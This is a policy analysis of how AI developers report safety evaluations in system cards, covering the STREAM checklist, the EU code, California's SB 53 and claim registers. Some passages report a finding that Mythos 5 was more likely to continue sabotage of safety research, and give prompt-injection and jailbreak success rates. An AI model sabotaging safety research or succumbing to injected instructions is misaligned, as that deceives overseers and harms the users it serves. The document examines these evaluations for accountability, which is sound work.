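| 5. Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores on the test and how the developer obtained them, or another comparison and a reason for using it |
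| 6. Interpretation | 5 | A conclusion connected to the evidence, findings that would have refuted it, a forecast for near-term models, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any notable disagreements |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give each scoring criterion a list of minimum elements and a further list for full credit. A report partially satisfies the criterion if it has all the minimum elements, and satisfies it if it also has all or most of the others. Scorers apply the first five categories to each benchmark separately and the sixth once to the whole report. A developer that withholds a detail because it is sensitive can still get credit if an outside party attests to it.

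A developer can meet these criteria by reporting enough information, even if the test itself is poor. For example, it could fully describe a multiple-choice quiz, including the number of questions, the graders and the human scores, even if success on the quiz had little to do with building a weapon. Another developer might run an excellent test but fall short of the criteria because it described the test badly.

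The first version of STREAM also doesn't cover red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. This limits its use for recent cards. According to MCNAIR's review, Anthropic's verdict on its CB-2 threshold depended mostly on red-teaming, so a reader would learn little about the evidence behind that verdict from a perfect STREAM score for the benchmarks.

### What three developers reported in 2025

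Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard existed. Usually, two of the three researchers scored each benchmark independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their verdicts to the companies for comment before finalising them.

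| Report | Criteria at least partially satisfied | Useful details included | Details omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test, and a clear account of changes to a test on laboratory protocols | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and the effect of using an easier format |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark | Human scores on the virology test, and a threshold for each benchmark | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and an example from a private set of questions |
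| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark | Confidence intervals on the virology test, and scores for earlier Gemini models | Human scores |

The denominators differ because some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automatic grader. This is probably also why the study counts 23 criteria instead of 28. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion at least partially, and for eight of those, at least one report satisfied it fully. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and specifying what would have falsified the conclusions.

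Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot by adopting one another's practices. For instance, Google could have added human scores from published studies, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have added confidence intervals.

Three cases in the study show how much a missing detail can matter. Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores next to those of older Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not whether its scores were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On the virology test, the humans had taken a harder version than the model, so even this comparison isn't entirely fair.)

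OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which requires a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI published its report before the recommendation, but it could still have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison.

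Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published none of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. They did know the number of questions, which is enough to estimate the uncertainty in a score. For example, a model that answers 23 of 33 questions correctly scores 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 83%, so a second model could score ten points higher by luck.

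Developers sometimes have good reasons for leaving these details out. An example question could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, so a developer could show them to an outsider who publicly confirms that the methods followed good practice. For falsification, developers could publish examples of results that would have raised their estimate of the risk, without committing to a fixed cutoff.

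The study is small, and its authors, who helped write the standard, caution that other people might score some criteria differently. The reports are more than a year old and came from developers that already published more than most, so the scores don't show how current cards or the whole industry would score.

### Scoring a result from 2026

The same kind of scoring works for the AI research result in Google's February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, but the three criteria below are not specific to biology. The verdicts follow the wording of the checklist, not the full scoring rubric.

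| Criterion | What Google reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4(i): representative performance statistics | An average score of 1.27 | Pass |
| 6(i): an overall conclusion, connected to the evidence | The conclusion that the model is below the critical level, and a score, but no explanation of how one supports the other | Partial pass |
| 1(ii): results that would rule the capability in or out | No score that would have triggered an alert | Fail |

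Google could correct both faults with one sentence, such as "An average of [score] would have reached our alert threshold, which we set on [date] because [reason]." Readers would know the model was very close to the threshold if the missing score were 1.3, and would be less concerned if it were 3. Google would then pass all three criteria, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the tasks resembled real AI research and whether the threshold was set at the right level.

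The middle verdict is the most debatable. A strict scorer could fail Google on 6(i) because putting a conclusion next to a number barely connects the two. This is why it helps for scorers to publish their reasons with their verdicts, as Reed and colleagues did.

### Audit cards and the AI Transparency Atlas

STREAM covers how a developer describes a test but barely addresses whether the people who ran it were independent. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed *Audit Cards* in 2025 to add this context to auditors' evaluations. An audit card reports who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. A finding that a model failed every dangerous task is stronger if the auditors had three months and a version without safeguards than if they had two days with the public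 version. Readers also need to know whether the developer could block publication, because if it could, the auditors may have published only their reassuring findings.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored entire sets of documentation. They first examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This variety makes cards hard to compare, so the researchers propose a common set of 20 to 30 essential fields and a machine-readable version of each card.

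The study's best-known figure, a chart caption's claim that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%" of the 100 cards, doesn't match the numbers in the text. About 65% of the cards included something on safety evaluation, and about 60% each covered bias and fairness and uses for which the model wasn't suitable. Only interpretability (research into how a model produces its outputs) fell well below half, at about 20%. The text does support a weaker claim, that developers often mentioned safety only superficially, while more than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture. These were also ordinary Hugging Face cards, so the results are weak evidence about system cards for frontier models.

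Mamirov and colleagues then scored public documents about 50 models. Their software searched for information on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Safety evaluation made up 25% of the total score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20%. The largest losses came from deception, where the documents lost 148 of a possible 200 points across all the models.

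Some leading developers, including Anthropic and xAI, scored about 80% in the study by Mamirov and colleagues, while Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework only 34%. These scores are compatible because the studies measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues measured whether a topic was covered in detail, and Stelling and colleagues measured how well a developer's written commitments matched good risk management. For example, a developer can write about cyberattacks in detail without defining how much risk it will accept.

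### What the EU code requires in a model report

European rules come closer than either of these scorecards to requiring an argument. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. One way to meet these duties is to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate compliance by other means.

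A company that signs the safety and security chapter must write a model report before it puts a model on the European market. It sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The most important requirements for someone checking claims are these:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
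- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- every evaluation result needed to understand the risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the company has drawn out the model's full abilities;
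- the limitations of the safeguards.

The first two requirements are close to what a safety case contains, though under the code the company can use any notation or none. The second requirement also resembles STREAM's criterion on falsification, which no report in the 2025 comparison satisfied.

The random samples are particularly useful because the company doesn't choose them. Suppose the automatic grader made a mistake on a fraction p of a large set of answers. The chance that five random samples include at least one such mistake is

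1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If the grader misgrades half of the answers, five random samples have about a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. If it misgrades 10%, the chance is only 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then provide a sufficiently large number. The AI Office also has to recognise the mistakes, which may require a biologist's expertise.

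The report can refer to information that the company has already given the AI Office, and it can cover several models if readers couldn't understand the risk assessment of one without the others. If a company relies on its new model being "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, it must justify the comparison. Google's statements that its Flash models showed no material improvement over earlier models are claims of this general type, and the code would require a justification for them in a report to the AI Office.

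Companies must update a report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, a new tool or more computing power at the time of use, has materially undermined its justification. For their most capable models, they must also send an update every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI relies on one of these exceptions when it skips an update because it will release a more capable model within a month. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, which makes it easier to find the text an older claim depended on.

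The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The company has to publish only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A company can therefore publish a vague card even if its private justification is detailed, so readers can't infer from the card how strong that justification is.

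### What California requires and forbids

California's main law on frontier models is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

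When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the transparency report.

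The word "summaries" gives developers a lot of freedom. A large developer could probably comply by stating that it tested for three risks, found each below its threshold and used two outside evaluators. The law doesn't require it to publish the number of test questions, the human baseline or the reason a model below the threshold is safe enough.

A developer may also remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to identify which claims depended on the missing evidence. Because a summary can already leave out most of the evidence, a developer will often have nothing to redact.

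The rule against false statements has more force. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so honest carelessness isn't a defence.

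A statement can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a developer writes that "outside biologists tested the model for weapons risk" when two biologists had spent an afternoon with a version that refused to answer any of their questions. Readers would probably conclude that the biologists had measured what the model could do. Whether a court found the statement misleading would depend on the rest of the card and on what the developer knew. This part of SB 53 normally wouldn't cover a false claim about how often a model invents historical dates, because that claim doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

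Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just large enough to face the strictest rules. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the exemption for reasonable statements in good faith and made assessments of internal use confidential. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

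### The first year of SB 53

Analysts disagree about how much checking California's SB 53 involves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

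The text of the law mostly supports the advocacy group. The state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, and the law protects employees who report dangers, but no official has a duty to compare a system card with the evidence behind it. The Carnegie report is more persuasive as an account of what the law could become. Its authors see SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A year after the law passed, they still treat the proper level of detail in safety frameworks as an open design choice. (Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports.)

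New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, groups Illinois' SB 315 with the other two laws as part of an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Readers can use a published framework as a standard to compare a system card with, but publishing one doesn't ensure that the card contains a separate claim for each part of that standard.

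California has started to add the missing checks. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind the registry, is concerned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. An audit card could disclose such a contract, but disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict.

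The two laws set rules for auditors but don't require every frontier developer to hire one. Newsom's proposals of 18 November would have the state itself set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are recommendations that developers don't yet have to follow.

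### Duties to publish, to justify and to be audited

A company can meet one of these duties while ignoring the others. Similarly, a restaurant might post its allergen list without explaining how its kitchen prevents contamination, or explain its precautions to an inspector who never visits. The table compares the requirements of the EU code and SB 53 for large developers.

| Duty | EU code | SB 53 |
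|---|---|---|
| Publish | A summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, with basic facts about the model |
| Justify | A detailed justification, sent to the AI Office, of why the risk is acceptable | Reasons for redactions and for material changes to the framework, but not for accepting the risk |
| Be audited | Independent outside evaluators in the model tests, or a justification for not using them | No audit, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
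| Write discrete claims | Not required | Not required |

The European duty in the third row is narrower than an audit of the whole report. An outside evaluator may test a model's skill in virology without reading the developer's argument that the model's overall risk is acceptable. The code also defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend financially on the developer. It is doubtful that a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer could meet that definition, even if its contract protects its right to reach its own conclusions.

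Neither text requires companies to state each claim separately. The code comes closer because it lists the justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and the results as separate items. But a company could write the justification as one paragraph that combines claims about capability and safeguards with a judgement about acceptable risk. An official would then have to separate the claims before checking them.

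A developer covered by both sets of rules could save work by writing one table of separate claims. The full table, with evidence and the conditions that would invalidate each claim, could go in the model report for the AI Office, and a shorter version could supply the summaries for California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a starting point for the policy behind such a table because it is based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and has sections on the contents of model reports and when to update them.

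### Whether liability makes claims vaguer

Penalties for false statements could give developers an incentive to write vaguely. The claim "our classifiers blocked 97% of weapons requests in July" is much easier to disprove than "we apply robust safeguards", but it also tells readers much more. SB 53 adds to this incentive because it forbids false statements without setting a minimum level of precision for true ones.

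But precise claims can also be safer for the developer. The claim about July covers one month's tests and one set of classifiers, so a jailbreak in September doesn't make it false as long as the logs and the grading support the figure. The phrase "robust safeguards" has no such limits, and it could well be misleading if the developer knew that users were regularly getting round its filters. The exemption for reasonable statements in good faith also favours a developer that recorded its evidence and doubts before publishing. A statement that the assessors are "somewhat uncertain", with the reasons, would be easier to defend than an unqualified assurance that later turned out to be wrong.

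This reply is strongest for a developer that expects someone to examine its evidence. It is weaker if enforcement depends on leaks and news reports, because a vague claim may never attract attention, while an outsider can test a precise one and publish the result. Developers may also worry that splitting a paragraph into numbered claims makes a court more likely to count each false claim as a separate violation. The law sets the penalty per violation but doesn't specify whether a paragraph with five false claims is one violation or five. But at $1 million each, even five violations would cost the smallest developer in the top tier 1% of its annual revenue.

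Requiring some precision would be better than weakening the rule against false statements, which would let developers make precise claims that were wrong. Developers would then also face consequences for leaving out an important fact. The EU code partly does this by requiring a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. For each conclusion that a model is below a threshold, California could require developers to publish the result that would have changed the conclusion. Google would then have had to publish that result for AI research beside Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27.

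## Extracting the claims from a published card and tracing their evidence

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to list their claims separately, so outside readers have to find them in the prose. Readers can record these claims in a claim register, a table with one row per claim that shows where the developer made it, what evidence the developer offers and whether that evidence is enough. Two people can compile the register from public documents, without access to the model.

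### The desk procedure

1. Choose one edition of the card and save a copy.
2. Decide what counts as a claim before starting to read.
3. Extract each claim as a discrete claim, with its location, the exact system it concerns and any conditions.
4. Have a second person do the same independently, then compare the two lists.
5. Link each claim to the passage, table or other document that the developer offers as evidence.
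6. Have both people assign a verdict independently, each with a one-sentence reason, before they discuss their disagreements.

The first step matters because cards change. Anthropic published two rounds of corrections to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 16 days of release.

The number of claims readers find depends on how they define a claim. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues count statements about what a system can or can't do and about threats that the developer has mitigated. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) counts anything that asserts or implies that a risk is acceptable, including a table that suggests this. "A safety committee approved the release" is a claim under Samadi's definition but probably not under Khuu and colleagues'. Khuu and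 colleagues would count a chemistry exam score as a claim about capability, but Samadi would count it only if it bears on safety. Two totals are therefore comparable only if the readers used the same definition.

A second reader also helps estimate how many claims both readers missed. Suppose the first reader finds 60 claims, the second finds 50, and 45 appear on both lists. The second reader found 75% of the first reader's claims. If she also found 75% of all the claims in the card, the total is about 50 / 0.75 ≈ 67. Together they found 65, so by this estimate they missed about two. The number missed is likely to be higher, because both readers tend to overlook the same hard cases, such as a claim contained in a single adjective.

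Agreement on verdicts can look better than it is when most claims get the same verdict. Suppose two readers each mark 40 of 50 claims as supported, and they agree about whether 42 of the 50, or 84%, are supported. If they had assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

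κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The readers have closed only half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, so their rules for assigning verdicts need work.

### The five verdicts

The examples below concern a garage's claim that all four tyres on a car have at least 3 mm of tread.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The published evidence, if accurate, is enough for the whole claim | The worksheet lists four depths of 3 mm or more |
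| Partly supported | The evidence is enough only for a narrower or weaker claim | The worksheet covers only the front tyres |
| Unsupported | The developer offers no evidence, or the evidence doesn't bear on the claim | The garage shows a receipt for new wipers |
| Contradicted | Published evidence conflicts with the claim | The worksheet lists one tyre at 2 mm |
| Not checkable from public material | The developer describes evidence but hasn't published enough of it to judge | The garage says it measured the tyres but won't show the worksheet |

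These verdicts assume the published evidence is accurate, so they don't establish whether a claim is true. Samadi recommends rating confidence in the evidence separately from the quality of the documentation. Confidence is high if the methods are public and outsiders have challenged or repeated the work, and low if the claim depends mainly on redacted or unspecified evidence. The framework is one author's proposal, but adding a confidence column to a register takes little work.

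Readers will probably find "unsupported" and "not checkable" the hardest verdicts to tell apart. Samadi gives little or no credit for work that a developer doesn't report, and partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains what it removed and why. By the same rule, a claim is unsupported if the developer mentions no evidence for it, even if the developer probably has some. Otherwise, developers could get a milder verdict by staying silent.

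A claim marked "not checkable" may still be true. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) listed every specific software vulnerability that Anthropic's public materials credited to its Mythos model, then kept only the six with enough public evidence to write an answer key, including the vulnerable code and a fix or official advisory. It had to leave out many of the most dramatic findings, such as flaws in closed-source browsers and attacks for which Anthropic had published only a hash. Anthropic may well be right about these, and some could become checkable once the details are public.

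### The GPT-5 card: 74 claims and 22 requirements

Khuu and colleagues extracted the claims from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5. One specialist in AI safety and one in machine learning identified the claims. A third expert, who works on requirements and safety-critical systems, then joined them for about ten hours of meetings over three weeks to reach a consensus. They found 74 claims. OpenAI hadn't listed what GPT-5 was supposed to achieve, so the team also inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed to address. One was that GPT-5 should hallucinate less than earlier models.

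The researchers also recorded which ambiguous terms OpenAI had defined. It had defined "jailbreak" and "deception", but the researchers had to supply meanings for "safeguard" and "sycophantic behavior". These definitions affected which evidence counted. For example, OpenAI defined deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A biased answer doesn't necessarily do this, so the researchers didn't link the bias test to the requirement on deception.

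They then drew justification diagrams, a format that Thomas Polacsek introduced in 2016. It has fewer kinds of element than GSN: a conclusion, the strategy for reaching it and the evidence for that strategy. Their simplest example is about fairness:

- Conclusion: GPT-5 is fair.
  - Strategy: Benchmarking model biases.
    - Evidence: BBQ benchmark result.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model's answers about people follow social stereotypes. Without evidence, the strategy would have no support and the conclusion would fail. Every box in the diagram is filled in, but the argument is still weak because OpenAI didn't define fairness and the diagram doesn't explain why a good BBQ score would make a model fair. Khuu and colleagues also cite research showing that the benchmark needs extra questions to cover biases specific to Korea. In a register, "GPT-5 is fair"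 would count as partly supported at best.

OpenAI may not have meant to claim this, though. It reported a benchmark score, and the researchers inferred the requirement. A register should therefore label inferred claims, so that a developer isn't blamed for failing to prove a claim it didn't make.

The diagrams and links exposed several other gaps:

- *Uneven coverage.* Of the 74 claims, 29 concern chemical and biological capabilities, while fairness and support for multiple languages have one each. One good test can be worth more than ten poor ones, but a single claim gives readers little to examine.
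- *Intentions without evidence.* One requirement concerns ongoing research into users' emotional dependence on the model. OpenAI offers no evidence for it, and a plan to do research isn't a measurable property of GPT-5.
- *Two risks under one heading.* OpenAI discusses chemical and biological capabilities together. When the researchers separated them, the case on chemical capabilities rested on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the biological case had three further strategies.
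- *Shared dependence.* Both of those cases rely on the safeguards, which account for half of the evidence in the diagram. If the safeguards failed, both cases would be much weaker.
- *Unidentified experts.* OpenAI mentions a campaign with 12 independent experts with PhDs but gives few details about them and doesn't explain why.

Tracing the links backwards, from evidence to requirements, is just as useful, because it shows which other conclusions to revisit if a test turns out to be faulty. Seven claims each bear on the same eight requirements, and a change to one claim can affect as many as ten.

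Khuu and colleagues studied only one card and did not report how often the first two specialists agreed. Some of the inferred requirements are doubtful. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats AI self-improvement as a source of severe risk. Khuu and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who wrote the card, which would catch misreadings like this. They also published each claim with a link to the original text, so another team could repeat the coding.

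### A sample register

The register below has one row for each verdict. Its claims come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. Every row except the fourth uses the edition of 25 June 2026.

| Claim | Location | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 has near-perfect accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions | Section 4.4.2 | 99.9% accuracy, without a system prompt | Supported |
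| METR's tests were consistent with Mythos 5 being well below the level of Anthropic's engineers | Executive Summary | METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks, but its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities (Section 2.3.8) | Partly supported: METR's conclusion is narrower and more tentative |
| Major governments would typically use Anthropic's models in more limited ways than Anthropic does | Section 2.4.3.2 | A general statement that governments adopt new technology cautiously | Unsupported: no data on governments' use |
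| Anthropic's overall assessment is that alignment risk is low (editions before 25 June) | Executive Summary | Section 2.4 rates the risk "very low" | Contradicted: Anthropic later corrected the summary |
| Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks | Section 3.1.2 | Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers fired consistently in its cyber tests, which hands requests to Opus 4.8, but gives no results for Fable 5 | Not checkable from public material |

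The exact wording of the first row matters. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". When the questions did contain the answer, Mythos 5 was right only 84.5% of the time, mostly because it still declined to choose. It also wrongly picked the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, compared with 17 for Mythos Preview. Those counts are small, but they are a reason not to broaden the first claim to "Mythos 5 is unbiased".

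The error in the fourth row made the summary less reassuring than the analysis behind it, so contradictions don't always favour the developer. But a reader who compared an uncorrected copy of the June card with Anthropic's September card, in which the rating rose to "low", would still have missed the increase.

Two careful readers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same claim. In the card's summary, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 scores between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. At least two kinds of coding test in the card could be relevant. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and none for Mythos Preview, which supports the claim. Another measures refusals of malicious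 coding requests. Mythos 5 refused 90.25%, fewer than Opus 4.8 (95.24%) or Mythos Preview (95.41%), which contradicts the claim. Anthropic probably meant the first test, because the previous sentence is about vulnerability to attacks. The register should still record both readings, because the second matters to readers who want to know whether the model will help write malware.

### Evidence that developers usually withhold

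Vishwarupe and colleagues describe five main types of frontier safety claim, the materials needed to evaluate each, and the usual gaps. A reader can use these descriptions to decide what to look for when filling in the evidence column. The example claims are illustrative.

| Type and example | Materials needed | What developers usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation: the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, model version and scoring rules | Prompts, instructions for raters and the reason for the threshold |
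| Alignment reduction: training cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training set-up, reward model (which scores outputs during training), evaluation code and the model before training | The reward model and evaluation code |
| Red-team summary: outsiders found no help with weapons above a threshold | Test protocol, threshold with its rationale, and scope of the tests | The protocol and the rationale |
| Controllability: the model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules and a model checkpoint | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
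| Risk-card summary: the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications and scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

The last column is the researchers' general judgement, not a count across cards. They also propose that if nobody outside the developer can review the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, the developer could mention the claim as context but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. In a register, this would mean flagging any release decision that depends on a "not checkable" row.

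The Norwegian research institute Simula looked for these problems in the card that the sample register covers. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others require large computing budgets or model versions that aren't public. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credits Anthropic with giving more information about how its model compares with competitors' models.

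The card has examples of both problems. Anthropic got its cyber results from Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and only a few trusted partners could use that model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators had to test Fable 5 instead. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on roughly 8% of its tasks, so an evaluator who wanted to measure Fable 5 alone would have to decide how to score those tasks.

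Someone who has only a published figure may be unable to tell that the test behind it was faulty. Anthropic found and reported such a fault in its test of how much a model can speed up AI training. It had been running the test on machines with different processors, which affected the results. When it repeated the test on one type of processor, the speed-up for Mythos Preview rose from 42 times to 61 times.

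Independent results can be hard to reproduce too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 213 reported results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, of which 186 came from third parties. Of the 213, 202 were reported without the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the maximum output length, or both. These include at least 175 of the third-party results. Published scores on one mathematics test, MATH-500, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and it is hard to tell why without the settings.

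Simula's other main criticism is that Anthropic reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". This is partly right. The card's summary doesn't mention a finding by AISI that, according to Simula, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. But the summary does mention that responses about suicide and self-harm got worse.

Reviewers' claims need the same checks as developers' claims. Simula's article also leaves out conditions. Anthropic explains that the outside testers started the model partway through tasks in which the earlier steps already worked against the research, then measured whether it continued. Continuing such sabotage is different from starting it unprompted. Simula also states that Mythos 5 is worse at blocking prompt injection. This is true compared with Mythos Preview on the coding test. On a separate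 benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, however, an attacker given 100 attempts had a 4.8% chance of success against Mythos 5, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

### Using language models to split and check claims

Three experts spent about ten hours in meetings on the GPT-5 card alone. Giving some of this work to a language model is most promising for the first draft of the list of claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a language model to split sentences into claims, then applies fixed rules to find claims that still combine several assertions, lack names or dates, or duplicate other claims. Repairing the list by rule reduced the share of claims that combined several assertions by 47–100%, depending on the model and the test.

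Some of the remaining errors would matter a lot in a system card. In one example, the software splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into two claims, and the second begins "He received the Nobel Prize". The check for missing names passes because Einstein's name appears in the first claim, so a separate check has to catch the pronoun. The equivalent error in a card would be a claim about "the model" that no longer identifies it as Mythos 5 without safeguards.

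The rules also don't apply to nouns joined by "and", such as "Paris and Berlin", because grammatically these don't add a second statement. So they would leave "chemical and biological capabilities" as one item, although the GPT-5 study found very different evidence for the two. Asking the language model to repair its own list isn't reliable, since it can create new bundled claims while fixing old ones. Tran and colleagues allow only one such attempt per sentence.

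Splitting too finely causes errors as well. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Hu and colleagues that aggressive splitting can harm fact-checking, and another by Lu and colleagues that the best claim size depends on the system checking it. For example, METR concluded that Mythos 5 is "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. A program that reduced this to "Mythos 5 can't automate research" would produce a claim that METR never made.

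Language models also make mistakes when they verify claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims in which the most obvious part was correct and a less obvious part was wrong. For instance, a claim might report two trends in a chart correctly but misstate how they are related. They used about 200 such claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. All eight commercial models they tested rejected fewer of these than of ordinary false claims. The table gives the chart results for three of the models.

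| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a correct obvious part rejected | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87.3% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 83.1% | 52.6% |

The stricter models also rejected almost half of the true claims, as the last column shows. Instructions had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to list every subclaim and accept the whole claim only if the evidence supported each one, it caught more false claims but rejected more true ones. When they told it to list the subclaims but accept anything the evidence didn't contradict, it became more lenient than it was without the list. Splitting a claim into subclaims doesn't make a check strict by itself, so the instructions must also specify what to do when evidence is missing.

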